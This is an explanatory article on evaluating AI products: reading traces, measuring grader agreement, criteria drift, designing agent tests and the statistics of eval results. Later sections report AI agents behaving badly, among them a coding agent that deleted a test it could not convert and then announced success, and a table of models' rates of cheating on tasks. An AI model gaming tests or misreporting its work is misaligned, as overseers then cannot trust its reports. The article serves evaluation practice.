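Open coding comes from sociology. In *The Discovery of Grounded Theory* (1967), Barney Glaser and Anselm Strauss argued that researchers should build theories from their interviews and field notes instead of collecting data to test a theory they already held. Researchers in this tradition label passages as they read, compare the labels, and stop when new material adds nothing, a point called theoretical saturation. Axial coding came later. Sociologists use it to work out how categories are related, including what causes what, while product teams mostly just use it to sort their labels into categories.

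Machine learning has its own tradition of reading through a system's mistakes. In the podcast, Husain shows an eight-year-old lecture on it by the computer scientist Andrew Ng. Strick van Linschoten, who has written history books, was struck by how much the work resembled a historian's and regretted that so few people from the humanities get to do it.

Husain and Shankar want one person, whom they call a "benevolent dictator", to do the reading. For a legal product this would be a lawyer, and for a leasing assistant someone who knows leasing, often the product manager. They argue that a committee makes the work so slow and expensive that teams give up. They also advise against leaving it to the developers, who may not see why a polite "we don't have that" is a failure. Large organisations and products that span several fields may need more than one reader, in which case they have to measure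 how well the readers agree.

Nurture Boss didn't follow this advice. According to the newsletter that announced *A Field Guide to Rapidly Improving AI Products*, the company's developers divided the conversations among themselves and still found the problem with dates. Noticing that a tour is on the wrong day doesn't take expertise. An expert matters more for conversations like the one about the study, where every statement is true.

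A single reader judges consistently, but can make the same mistake every time. If the clinic's only reader thinks family history is padding, they won't record that the scribe leaves it out.

### What a hundred traces can miss

Husain and Shankar advise reading until new traces stop revealing failure modes or changing the existing ones. Shankar says that some people find they need only 40 or 60 traces, or even 15, and that it takes a few rounds to develop a sense of when to stop. A reader who stops at that point has probably seen the common failures but may have missed rare ones.

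Suppose a failure mode affects a share p of all traces. One random trace is free of it with probability 1 − p, and n random traces are all free of it with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of seeing it at least once is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

| Share of traces affected | Chance of seeing it in 30 traces | In 100 traces | In 1,000 traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 79% | 99.4% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 26% | 63% | over 99.9% |
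| 0.1% | 3% | under 10% | 63% |

Someone who reads 100 traces will almost certainly see a failure that affects one conversation in 20, but will probably miss one that affects one in 1,000. To have a 95% chance of seeing the rarer failure, they would have to read about 3,000 traces, which would take 25 hours at 30 seconds each.

A team that reads 100 random traces and finds no invented drug allergies can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 3% of its notes contain one. If 3% of notes did, a random sample of 100 would still include none of them about 5% of the time (0.97^100 ≈ 0.05).

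All of this assumes the reader recognises every failure. If she notices a problem in only half the traces where it occurs, her chance of finding one that affects 1% of traces falls from 63% to 39%.

The reader can roughly estimate from her notes how much she has yet to see. In 1953 the statistician I. J. Good published a method, which he credited to Alan Turing, for estimating how many species a naturalist has missed. The chance that the next observation is of a new kind is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the number of observations. If four failure modes turned up only once in 100 random traces, then the first failure in about 4% of further traces will probably be one that isn't on her list.

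Missing a rare failure is usually acceptable, as with a formatting error that affects one message in 1,000, but not when the failure is severe. Suppose a leasing assistant tells one customer in 1,000 that the building doesn't accept children, which is usually illegal in the United States. At 50,000 conversations a year, that would affect 50 families, yet someone who reads 100 traces has less than a 10% chance of seeing a single case.

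A team has to look for failures like this on purpose. It could search all its traces for the word "children", or write requests that test the product's rules, as Husain and Shankar suggest when a random sample reveals few problems. Although they otherwise distrust ready-made scores, they also suggest sorting traces by one, such as a hallucination score, and reading those at either extreme. These searches are good at finding rare failures but can't show how rare they are, because the resulting traces aren't a random sample.

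### Letting an agent help with the search

In the 2025 podcast, the host asked Shankar whether an agent might one day write the notes. "Oh, no. No, no, no," she replied, though she was happy for a model to help sort them.

By September 2026, she and Husain had revised their instructions. The reader now starts by annotating at least 30 traces alone, because an agent's early guesses can sway the reader, who may then miss failures that only someone who knows the product would see. An agent then searches the remaining traces for likely examples of the failures the reader found, and the reader accepts or rejects each suggestion. She and Husain still recommend a varied pool of about 100 traces, but the reader no longer has to go through them all in order.

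*Automating Error Analysis* (Husain, 2026) describes Error Discovery, a tool Shankar has built for this. The tool updates the list of failure modes as the person annotates, checks earlier traces for each new pattern, and uses the labels so far to choose which trace to show next. Glaser and Strauss similarly advised sociologists to choose their next interviews according to what their emerging theory still lacked.

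The new procedure saves a lot of reading, but it makes the results harder to interpret. Thirty random traces have only a 26% chance of including a failure that affects 1% of conversations. If the agent then looks only for failures the reader has described, it may never find one that was missing from those 30. Husain and Shankar reduce this risk by having the agent group the traces first and choose a varied starting set. Even so, a team that wants to know how often a failure occurs should count it in a separate random sample, because traces that an agent picked for looking faulty will exaggerate the rate.

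Husain and Shankar still oppose letting a model invent the categories from scratch, mainly because it lacks information about what the company wants. In the podcast, Shankar bets that ChatGPT would approve the conversation in which the assistant offers a virtual tour, because nothing in the trace shows that the building doesn't have one. But when they tried ChatGPT on the bathroom conversation in *How to Master AI Evals*, it did flag that the assistant had ignored the customer's request. They still expected it to miss the stray asterisks because it couldn't tell that the reply was a text message. The hidden instructions specified that the assistant answers text messages, though, so a careful model could have inferred it.

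For *What works (and what doesn’t) when automating error analysis* (2025), Atla, which builds evaluation tools, had expert annotators go step by step through about 50 failed runs from Tau-Bench, a benchmark for customer service agents. It also built an LLM judge to do the same job. When people checked the judge's work on new runs, they agreed with 88.5% of the places where it had found an error, but with only 64.3% of its explanations.

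Atla then compared two ways of grouping the explanations. The first put many of them into a single prompt and asked a model for patterns. The second turned each explanation into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, grouped explanations with similar lists, and then had a model describe each group. Another LLM judge rated 87.5% of the second method's patterns as specific, against 54.7% of the first's. That fits Husain's complaint about vague categories, although the judge had caught only 71% of the relevant cases in a small check.

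Models have improved since then. In September 2026, Husain (2026) tried a new Anthropic tool on traces from an apartment-leasing assistant. The tool found problems with handoffs, formatting and voice calls, and he called it the strongest performance he had seen from a tool that looks for issues in one go. But he objected that it then listed possible failures and recommended writing a test for one of them before he and his colleague had read any conversations. They couldn't tell whether the problem was real or worth fixing.

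It is no longer safe to assume a model will approve every faulty trace. The better reason to read some traces first is that people need to know the data well enough to judge the model's suggestions.

### Long runs and teams of agents

An agent's run may have dozens of steps, and few people can read one that long in 30 seconds. Strick van Linschoten reports that Husain suggests building a viewer that shows only the important parts and, at least in the first round, judging only the final result.

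Husain and Shankar use a table called a transition failure matrix to find where runs break down. Each row is the last step that succeeded, and each column is the step that failed. Suppose 40 runs of an agent that answers questions from a database have failed, and 22 of them fall in the cell where the agent wrote a query but couldn't run it. The team would know to look at query execution first.

Reviewing runs step by step also seems to help automated graders. When Atla gave an LLM judge a whole run at once, the judge caught 55% of the failed runs. It caught 72% when Atla added notes on the individual steps.

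Researchers have used error analysis to study many agent systems at once. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, looked at systems in which several agents share a task, such as writing a piece of software. Following Glaser and Strauss, six expert annotators worked without a ready-made list of errors, and each spent more than 20 hours on the traces. From 150 traces they arrived at 14 failure modes in three categories:

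- **System design:** for example, an agent disobeys the task specification, repeats steps or loses the conversation history.
- **Misalignment between agents:** for example, an agent ignores what another has told it or fails to ask for clarification.
- **Task verification:** for example, the system stops too early or doesn't check its result properly.

Because they wanted other people to use this list, they had to show that different annotators would apply it in the same way. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

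κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of labels on which two people agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Cemri and colleagues reached 0.88, which would mean about 96% actual agreement if chance alone produced 70%.

The annotators reached the 0.88 agreement score over three rounds of comparing labels and revising the definitions. The score therefore shows that people who have revised the definitions together can apply them consistently, but not that another group starting from the same traces would come up with the same 14 failure modes.

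Atla's annotators agreed far less about error types when they used a fixed list. They scored 0.865 on a similar scale (Krippendorff's alpha) for where the errors were, but only 0.094 for which type each one was. When they instead wrote free comments, which Atla sorted afterwards, agreement on the type rose to 0.759. Atla's annotators were labelling single steps and used a different list, so the two studies aren't directly comparable. Still, it seems that experts can readily agree on where something went wrong and yet disagree about what to call it. This supports writing notes first and sorting them later. It also means that a team with only one reader can't know whether a second would have produced similar counts.

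Once they had their definitions, Cemri and colleagues used a language model to label 1,642 traces, far more than six people could have read closely. The systems they studied used models that are now old, so the frequencies are out of date. The definitions may last longer, but they don't fit every system.

*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) examines agents that work for different people and keep their information private. Several of the 14 failure modes, including lost conversation history and repeated steps, require a shared process, so they don't arise there. New failures also appear, such as an agent never discovering that another agent has an ability it needs.

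*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) covers only runs that ended in a wrong answer. That is a sensible way to study how errors spread, but it doesn't show how often the same communication problems occur in successful runs. If agents ignore each other just as often when they get the right answer, ignoring each other may not be why they fail. A product team that reads only its failed traces has the same problem, which is another reason to start with a random sample.

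## Why the standard of a good answer changes while people grade

The counts in an error analysis depend on what the grader accepts as a good answer, and that standard can change as she grades. Suppose a doctor is grading notes from the clinic's AI scribe, partly on whether they are concise. At first she fails any note longer than 150 words. By the thirtieth note, she has read several long ones in which every line would matter to the next clinician, and she starts passing notes of 200 words. This change in a grader's standard, caused by the grading itself, is called criteria drift.

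Her pass rate could also rise for other reasons. The vendor might update the model to write shorter notes, so more would pass under the same standard. The clinic might take on more patients with several illnesses, whose doctors need longer notes. That would be a good reason to change the standard, but it would come from the users, not from grading. Or she might be inconsistent, failing a 200-word note in the morning and passing a similar one when she is tired. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people who graded chatbot answers over several rounds kept disagreeing, partly because each had a personal threshold for "good enough".

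The doctor can find out which it is by grading some of the saved notes again. The text is identical, so a new model can't be the reason for a different grade. If she now passes notes she used to fail, can say why, and still has the same kinds of patients, her standard has probably drifted. If her grades change in both directions and she can't give a reason, she is being inconsistent.

Some engineers use the term more loosely. According to a summary by AI Engineer, which runs conferences, one speaker in a 2025 talk also applied it to an automated grader that became erratic when its underlying model changed.

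### What "concise" can mean

People often run together the quality they care about, the way they measure it, the number they get and the threshold for "good".

| | For a concise note | How it could change |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | Quick to read, with everything the next clinician needs | The doctor realises that repetition bothers her more than length |
| Measurement | Count the words | She counts repeated facts instead |
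| Number | 200 words | Only if the note or the measurement changes |
| Threshold | 150 words or fewer | She raises it to 220 |

The word "metric" adds to the confusion because people use it for the method of counting, the resulting count of 200, and sometimes the rule that 200 is too many.

*Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) borrows a similar scheme from the social sciences, where researchers have long had to measure contested ideas such as democracy. It distinguishes between a broad idea, its explicit definition, the instruments that measure it and the resulting measurements. This lets people without technical training argue about the definition while others check whether the instrument fits it. People must also decide where to set a threshold. The doctor and the engineer may agree that a note has 200 words and still disagree about whether that is too long, and a more accurate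 word counter won't settle the disagreement.

### The study that named criteria drift

Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, noticed criteria drift while watching people use EvalGen, a tool they had built to help developers write automatic checks. It works as follows:

1. GPT-4 reads the product's prompt and suggests criteria in plain English, which the user can edit, delete or add to.
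2. For each criterion, GPT-4 writes several possible checks. Each is either a piece of code or a prompt for an LLM judge, and it passes or fails an output.
3. Meanwhile, the user marks a sample of outputs good or bad.
4. For each criterion, EvalGen keeps the check that best matches those grades, and then shows a report card.

For "concise", the code might count words, while the LLM judge might be asked whether the answer contains padding.

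Before the study with users, the researchers compared EvalGen with SPADE, an earlier method that selects criteria automatically. One test used 84 summaries of medical calls, which had to leave out anything that identified the patient. The other used 100 product descriptions written for online shoppers. Two researchers had graded every output by hand. SPADE received all these grades, while EvalGen received only 16 per task, plus criteria the researchers chose.

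| | Medical: EvalGen | Medical: SPADE | Products: EvalGen | Products: SPADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks in the final set | 3 | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| Bad outputs caught | 33% | 33% | 73% | 49% |
| Good outputs wrongly failed | 10% | 10% | 39% | 39% |

With people helping to choose the criteria, EvalGen produced a shorter list than SPADE, and the list worked at least as well. To check that descriptions were positive, SPADE generated code that searched for phrases such as "never order", whereas EvalGen used an LLM judge to assess the whole description. But both methods missed two-thirds of the bad medical summaries. The comparison covers only two tasks, and the people who chose EvalGen's criteria were on the team that had graded the outputs, an advantage a new user would lack.

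For the user study, the researchers recruited nine people who built products with language models, including engineers, startup executives and consultants. Each had up to 40 minutes with the tool and 100 tweets. GPT-3.5 Turbo had extracted up to three well-known people or things from each tweet, with instructions not to extract hashtags.

Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they came across new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two participants had started by failing any answer that included something other than a proper noun. After seeing how much the answers varied, they wanted to require only that most of the items be proper nouns. This changed the threshold but not the quality they were judging or how they measured it.

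Two participants had graded some outputs before choosing any criteria, but the researchers saw people who graded first still refine their criteria as they graded more, and even go back to change earlier grades. One participant instead twice marked an output as bad only to be consistent with previous grades, which hides the change in that person's standard.

The hashtags caused another problem, because two participants used much the same words to mean different things. If a tweet contained "#Nike", one wanted the model to ignore Nike altogether, while the other wanted "Nike" without the hash sign. EvalGen gave them the same check, which looked for a hash sign and so suited only the second participant. The first could state the criterion precisely only after grading several answers. Another participant, who was also unsure about hashtags, said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

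A study of nine people working on one task can show that criteria drift happens, but not how common it is. The participants had also answered a call for people interested in checking automated graders, so they may have thought about their criteria more than most people do.

### What people add after reading the outputs

Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2024), in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, tested criteria drift more directly. They asked five dietitians, five maths teachers and ten people who had used such services to write criteria for judging answers to three requests in their field, such as advice on a breakfast cereal. The participants first wrote criteria from the request alone, then revised or added to them after reading three models' answers. Five language models did the same exercise.

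People added useful requirements after reading the answers. One dietitian ruled out the paleo diet and carb cycling after an answer recommended them. A maths teacher who had read an overlong explanation added that the answer should not describe what the discriminant, part of the quadratic formula, does. That rule is much more precise than "be concise", and a teacher would be unlikely to write it without first reading such an explanation.

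The experts' attention also shifted towards presentation. Before reading the answers, the dietitians wrote no criteria about whether an answer was easy to understand, but afterwards they wrote 4.2 such criteria on average. They may have noticed a real need, or the neat headings and bullet points may have impressed them. Nobody in the study spent the extra time thinking without seeing any answers, so people might have come up with some of the new criteria without reading them.

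In *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026), one participant's criteria for medical cases included blood loss. The participant added the patient's age after noticing that losing blood is more dangerous for a child. *iRULER* (2026) reports that people found logical flaws in their own rubrics (written scoring guides) when they applied them to real writing.

### When a whole public becomes harder to please

Standards can also change over months, and grading is only part of the reason. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied 1.26 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare answers from two anonymous models. Voters can pick a winner, call a tie or say that both answers are bad. The study used only models with fixed versions, so a change in the votes on a pair was unlikely to come from the models.

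Between May 2023 and August 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes for the same pair of models rose by an average of 1.71 percentage points a month, a large change given that the share averaged 17.1% over the period. The rise persisted when the researchers controlled for the language, difficulty and type of the prompts, although they didn't have the prompts' text. People had become less willing to call either answer acceptable, but their view of which was better had hardly changed, since in 2024 the stronger model in a pair still won about the same share of the votes that picked a winner.

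Some of this could be criteria drift. In any given month, people who had already voted at least ten times were 2.56 points more likely to reject both answers. But newcomers were also harsher the later they arrived, by 1.25 points a month, and voting on the site can't have changed their standard before their first vote. Chen and colleagues think people got used to better models. That is plausible, but the researchers had no record of which other models the voters were using. We also can't tell from the votes whether people raised their threshold or noticed more faults.

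### Can anyone write the full standard first?

Shankar and colleagues conclude that nobody can completely determine the criteria before people have judged some outputs. Their argument has three premises:

1. People need criteria to grade outputs.
2. They discover some of their criteria by grading.
3. Some criteria depend on the particular outputs they have seen.

People can grade without written criteria. The doctor can dislike a rambling note before she can explain what is wrong with it, which the researchers compare to a US Supreme Court justice's remark about recognising obscenity when he saw it. But she needs to put her criteria into words for a colleague or a computer program to grade the way she does.

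There is good evidence that people discover criteria by grading, but this alone doesn't mean they couldn't write them in advance. A doctor knows that blood loss is worse for a child, and would have said so if asked. With more time or a good checklist, people could write down many such criteria. The dietitians set exact limits for sugar, fibre and protein before they saw any answers.

The argument rests mainly on the claim that some criteria depend on the outputs. For example, some participants relaxed the rule about proper nouns. The researchers also suggest that the acceptable length of an answer may depend on the lengths people have seen. They doubt that more time would settle such criteria, which could keep changing with new outputs, much as courts keep refining the law when new cases come up. But 40-minute sessions can't show whether people's criteria would settle after a week.

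Some standards also don't depend on the outputs. If a reminder has to fit into a single text message of 160 characters, people can set that limit without reading any reminders. The evidence supports the more modest conclusion that when quality is a matter of judgement, a standard written in advance will usually be incomplete.

### How a changing standard can flatter a model

If graders adjust their standard to fit the outputs, they can end up accepting whatever the model tends to do. Suppose most of the scribe's notes have about 200 words. The doctor gets used to them and raises her limit from 150 words to 220, and the pass rate rises from 20% to 90% even though no note has improved. A vendor selling the scribe has a reason to encourage this.

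Szymanski and colleagues raise the same worry. They ask whether they saw genuine criteria drift or something closer to overfitting, where a rule suits the examples it came from but works badly on others. After reading the answers, experts, ordinary users and language models all tended to write criteria that rewarded features the answers already had. The models did this most and, unlike the people, didn't add criteria for what was missing or wrong. A team that lets a model write its rubric from the answers may therefore turn the answers' mistakes into requirements.

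Reading outputs can also make a standard stricter. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) describes comparing a model's outputs during training to add new grading criteria. Some of these criteria penalised attempts to win marks by listing too much, a tactic that a rubric rewarding only completeness would encourage.

The doctor can check her change to the standard by asking whether she would accept the same reason if a colleague had written the notes. "Patients with three illnesses need more words" would pass this test, but "the scribe always writes about 200 words" would not.

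### Dates, regrading and held-out notes

A team can let its standard change and still limit the damage. The simplest precaution is to date each version of the rubric, record why it changed, and note which version graders used for each score. Readers can then see, for example, that the word limit rose from 150 to 220, and judge the reason for themselves.

The team should also regrade its old cases whenever the rubric changes. In this hypothetical example, the clinic grades 50 notes from each of two versions of the scribe:

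| | Pass at 150 words | Pass at 220 words |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | 10 | 45 |
| New version | 9 | 46 |

If the team graded the old version with a 150-word limit and the new one with a 220-word limit, it would report a rise from 20% to 92%. When both versions are graded with the same limit, whether 150 or 220 words, their results differ by one note.

Chen and colleagues applied the same idea to 18 frequently judged models. They used votes on other unchanged models to estimate how much voters' harshness changed each month, then subtracted that change. This reduced the average rise in "both are bad" votes from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

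Held-out examples, which nobody reads until the rubric is finished, can show whether it works on cases that didn't shape it. Lee and Kahng (2026), in *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution*, asked 16 people to write instructions for a model that moderates online comments. Their tool suggested difficult cases, saved the ones people labelled and reran them all after every revision. The participants then labelled 20 new comments. The model's agreement with their labels scored 0.69, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.56 when they used a simpler tool. The full tool also suggested new wording for the instructions, so rerunning the saved cases may not explain all of the improvement.

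Held-out notes from the same scribe won't reveal every problem. If the doctor has learned to tolerate the scribe's padding, she will probably tolerate it in those notes too. Including some notes by human doctors or a rival product would make the padding easier to notice.

### Writing the rubric before seeing any output

An outside tester who writes a rubric before seeing the model's answers can't be accused of fitting it to the model. Szymanski and colleagues recommend that experts start this way, so that their professional knowledge shapes the standard before any polished answer can influence them. They also recommend that experts review the outputs afterwards if there is time, since some failures are hard to imagine beforehand.

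The tester can trust some results of a fixed rubric more than others. A note that records a physical examination that never took place is wrong regardless of the other notes. If a note fails for exceeding 150 words, the tester has to show that the limit reflects what clinicians need. Passing every item shows only that a product avoids the failures on the list.

A pilot round would help, and the tester could run one without the vendor's records. In *EverydayBench* (2026), a benchmark of everyday digital tasks, at least three people write the criteria for each task, try them on good and bad pilot outputs, and revise them until the criteria accept valid alternatives and penalise known failures. The tester could do the same with a few dozen notes, then grade a fresh set with both the original and revised rubrics. If the scribe does well only under the revised rubric, readers should look closely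 at what changed.

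## Turning known failures into repeatable tests

Once a team has described a failure mode and agreed on what a good answer looks like, it can write a test and rerun it after every change to the product. In its January 2026 guide, Anthropic warns that teams without tests wait for complaints, fix each problem and hope the fix hasn't broken something else.

Take the leasing assistant that booked a second tour when a customer wanted to move the first. To test for this, its developers could set up a database in which the customer has one tour, at 2 pm on Tuesday, and send the assistant the message, "Can I come a day later, same time?" The assistant passes if the customer ends up with exactly one tour, at 2 pm on Wednesday.

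### The parts of a test

Anthropic defines a task as a starting situation and a condition for success. Each attempt is a trial, and a team usually runs several because outputs vary. A grader scores the result. The evaluation harness is the software that sets up the database, runs the trials, saves the traces and adds up the scores. The agent harness is the software that gives the model its instructions and tools, so a score always describes the model and its agent harness together.

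The condition for success should be clear enough for two experts to reach the same verdict independently. "Handles rescheduling well" is too vague, but "one tour, at 2 pm on Wednesday" is fine. The task also has to state every requirement the grader checks. If the customer hadn't written "same time", the assistant could reasonably have booked 3 pm and failed.

Before testing the assistant, someone should move the tour by hand and run the grader on the result. This reference solution shows that the task is possible and that the grader accepts a correct answer. It also makes sense to run the grader on the original double booking, which it should reject.

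The team also needs tasks that call for the opposite behaviour. If every task involves moving a tour, an assistant that always cancels the existing booking could get a perfect score, even though some customers want to see two apartments. Anthropic had this problem with web search in Claude. Its team had to test questions that need a search, such as the weather, alongside ones that don't, such as who founded Apple. Getting the balance right took many rounds.

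Anthropic recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures. Developers can find them in their existing manual checks, the bug tracker and the support queue. The five practitioners whom Lee and Kahng interviewed often had only informal test sets, but these were closely tied to their products. Teams whose tools turn questions into database queries sorted their tasks into easy, medium and hard. Builders of customer-facing chatbots tested them with nonsensical requests, and some vendors checked that the model never mentioned a client's competitors.

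Because the tasks come from failures, an assistant that passes only 80% of them might still handle 99% of ordinary conversations correctly.

### What the agent said and what it changed

The clinic with the AI scribe could use all three kinds of grader.

| Grader | What it could check in a note | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Whether there is a heading for allergies | Rejects valid answers that nobody anticipated |
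| Language model | Whether the note keeps every "no" from the consultation | Makes mistakes of its own, so people have to check it |
| Person | Whether an omission would matter to the next clinician | Slow and expensive |

Anthropic recommends grading tests with code where possible, with models where code is too rigid, and with people sparingly. Descript, which makes a video-editing agent, started with human graders and moved to LLM judges, which people still check from time to time.

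For an agent, the grader should usually check what has changed in the world, because the agent's own account can be wrong. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study of 8,600 real coding-agent sessions for the research organisation Transluce, found that the agent seriously misrepresented its success in around 2% of them. One agent, assigned to convert a set of software tests to a new format, deleted a test it had failed to convert, then announced that the tests were converted.

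A grader that read only the announcement or only ran the remaining tests would have passed this agent, since a deleted test can't fail. To catch the problem, the grader also has to check that all the original tests still exist.

Anthropic advises against requiring an exact sequence of steps, because agents often find valid routes that the test's designers didn't think of. But its example test for a refund agent does require the agent to verify the customer's identity and refund no more than $100. These requirements make sense because paying the right amount to an unverified customer would still be a failure. The example also uses an LLM judge to assess whether the agent was sympathetic and explained the outcome clearly, which payment records can't show.

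### Tests of new abilities and regression tests

A test of a new ability should have a low pass rate at first, because the product can't yet do the task reliably. If the product passes the rescheduling task 30% of the time in March and 98% in June, the team can move the task to the regression tests, which cover what the product already does and should pass nearly every time. A later drop would suggest that something has broken.

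Fixes often cause new failures. Most of Lee and Kahng's interviewees preferred to fix problems by changing the prompt, which takes seconds. But a new rule such as "always cancel the old tour" could make the model cancel a tour that a customer wants to keep when booking a second one. The team won't notice unless it reruns the tasks that used to pass.

Regression tests can raise false alarms. If each of 50 tasks succeeds 99% of the time, all 50 will pass in only about 60% of runs. A team that sees one failure should rerun that task several times before looking for a bug.

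Tests of new abilities eventually become too easy. The code review company Qodo was at first unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5 because Qodo's tests gave the model one attempt at a short task and so didn't show its improvements on longer work. Qodo then built tests that measured those improvements.

### Succeeding once or succeeding every time

Suppose an agent succeeds in 75% of trials. Practitioners use two measures to describe how it does over k trials. Pass@k is the chance of at least one success, and pass^k is the chance that every trial succeeds. If each trial succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

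pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

| Number of trials | At least one success | Success every time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 3 | 98% | 42% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 6% |

The 98% figure applies when a tool can make several attempts and reliably pick out a good one. For example, a programmer could have a coding agent write three fixes for a bug, run the software's tests on each, and keep one that passes. If she had no way to tell which fixes were correct, her chance of keeping a working one would be only 75%.

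The 42% figure is the right measure for an assistant that deals directly with customers, because a customer who moves three tours over a few weeks expects all three changes to work. For all three to work for 95% of such customers, the assistant would have to succeed in about 98.3% of trials.

A team can't work out these figures from an agent's average score alone. If an agent always passes three-quarters of the tasks and always fails the rest, its average and both of the other figures are 75%, however many trials it gets. The team has to run each task several times and look at each task's results separately. This also shows whether the agent is unreliable, or reliable but unable to do certain tasks.

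### What a gain of three tasks shows

An assistant might pass 40 of 50 tasks, then 43 after the team changes the prompt. Its score has risen from 80% to 86%, but that is not yet strong evidence that the new prompt is better.

The 50 tasks are a sample of all the tasks the team could have written, and another 50 would have given a somewhat different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out how to estimate this uncertainty. For n independent tasks with a pass rate of p, the standard error is

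SE = √[p(1 − p) / n]

and the 95% margin is 1.96 times that. With 50 tasks and a pass rate of 80%, the standard error is about 5.7 points and the margin about 11, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 69% to 91%. Reducing the margin to three points would take nearly 700 tasks.

The formula is also unreliable for small test sets. If the assistant passes all 50 tasks, the formula gives a margin of zero, as if the assistant could never fail. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found this problem in real results from a benchmark of 20 questions, where some of the other intervals extended past 100%. They also simulated thousands of test sets. In those with 100 questions, intervals meant to contain the true rate 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time.

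They recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which takes one line of code. For a perfect score on 50 tasks, the Wilson interval runs from 93% to 100%. For 40 passes out of 50, it runs from 67% to 89%, which is close to what the simple formula gives.

The margin on a difference between two versions is wider still, because both scores are uncertain. If the team compares only the averages, its six-point gain has a margin of about 15 points. But both versions attempted the same tasks, so the team can do better by comparing them task by task. It gives each task a difference, d: +1 if only the new version passed, −1 if only the old one did, and 0 if they had the same result. Then

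SE_paired = √[Var(d) / n]

The next table gives three possible results for the same 50 tasks, starting each time from 40 passes.

| Newly passed | Newly failed | Gain | Margin from averages | Margin task by task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 6 points | ±15 | ±7 |
| 8 | 5 | 6 points | ±15 | ±14 |
| 6 | 0 | 12 points | ±13 | ±9 |

Comparing results task by task helps most when the two versions tend to pass and fail the same tasks. It would let the team detect the gain in the last row, which would be uncertain from the averages alone. Even with this comparison, neither of the six-point gains is clear. If changes in either direction were equally likely, three changed tasks would all go the same way 25% of the time, and six would do so only 3% of the time.

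The team should also look at which tasks changed. In the second row, the new prompt may have broken five things that used to work, and a rise in the average would hide that.

Running each task more than once reduces the uncertainty caused by variation in the model's answers, but not the uncertainty caused by the choice of tasks. In an example by Miller where the model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across tasks, running each task twice cuts the variance by a third, and unlimited trials would cut it by two-thirds. Miller also advises against lowering the temperature just to make scores more consistent, because that changes the behaviour the team is trying to measure.

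The formulas assume that the tasks are unrelated. A team that rewords ten complaints in five ways each has 50 tasks but may learn little more than it would from ten. On one reading benchmark with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the simple one. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Messing found that typical test procedures report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. If that applied to the leasing assistant's tests, the 11-point margin would be about 18 to 28 points.

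A simple precaution is to run the unchanged product twice, because one model's scores on two runs can differ by more than the reported gap between two models (*evalci*, 2026). If the old leasing assistant passes 40 tasks one day and 43 the next, a score of 43 with the new prompt is not evidence that the prompt helped.

Small test sets are still useful early in development. Anthropic recommends 20 to 50 tasks at that stage because changes often have large effects. Nurture Boss's improvement with dates would be clear with only 20 tasks. Detecting gains of two points at a time in a mature product takes far more.

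### Tests that mark good work wrong

A precise score doesn't help if the test is wrong. τ2-bench, the successor to Tau-Bench, includes a customer service task about booking a flight. According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy and used it to get the customer a better result than the test's designers had expected. The grader marked this as a failure. An airline might agree with the grader, since it would probably prefer to close the loophole. The designers hadn't noticed that the policy's wording and purpose could differ, so they hadn't decided which one the agent should follow.

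Other tasks are unfair to any agent. Some tasks in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of technical jobs, asked for a script without saying where to save it, but the grader checked only one location, so an agent could write a perfect script and still fail. METR found tasks in its own benchmark that told agents to reach a certain score when the grader required them to exceed it, so models that followed the instruction scored worse than models that ignored it.

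Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers. An Anthropic researcher then found that the grader rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…". Some instructions were ambiguous, and some tasks involved randomness that made it impossible to reproduce the expected result exactly. After Anthropic fixed the errors and switched to a less restrictive agent harness, the same model scored 95%. The two scores don't show how much each change contributed, but the original 42% greatly understated the model's ability.

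Mistakes in a test's setup can also inflate scores. In some of Anthropic's internal tests, the evaluation harness didn't start each trial with a clean copy of the code. Claude did better on certain tasks because it could look through the git history, a record of changes to the code, left over from earlier trials.

A team can catch many of these mistakes by checking that a reference solution passes. If it doesn't have one, a very low score is a useful warning. Anthropic says that when a frontier model fails a task in all of many trials, the task is usually broken. A task that is too easy won't produce a low score, so suspiciously good results need checking as well.

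### Agents that pass by cheating

An agent can also get a good score by exploiting a weakness in the test instead of doing the job, which researchers call reward hacking. The security company Gray Swan began publishing cheating rates in December 2026. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table combines these figures with others from the same test that Faisal (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*.

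| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

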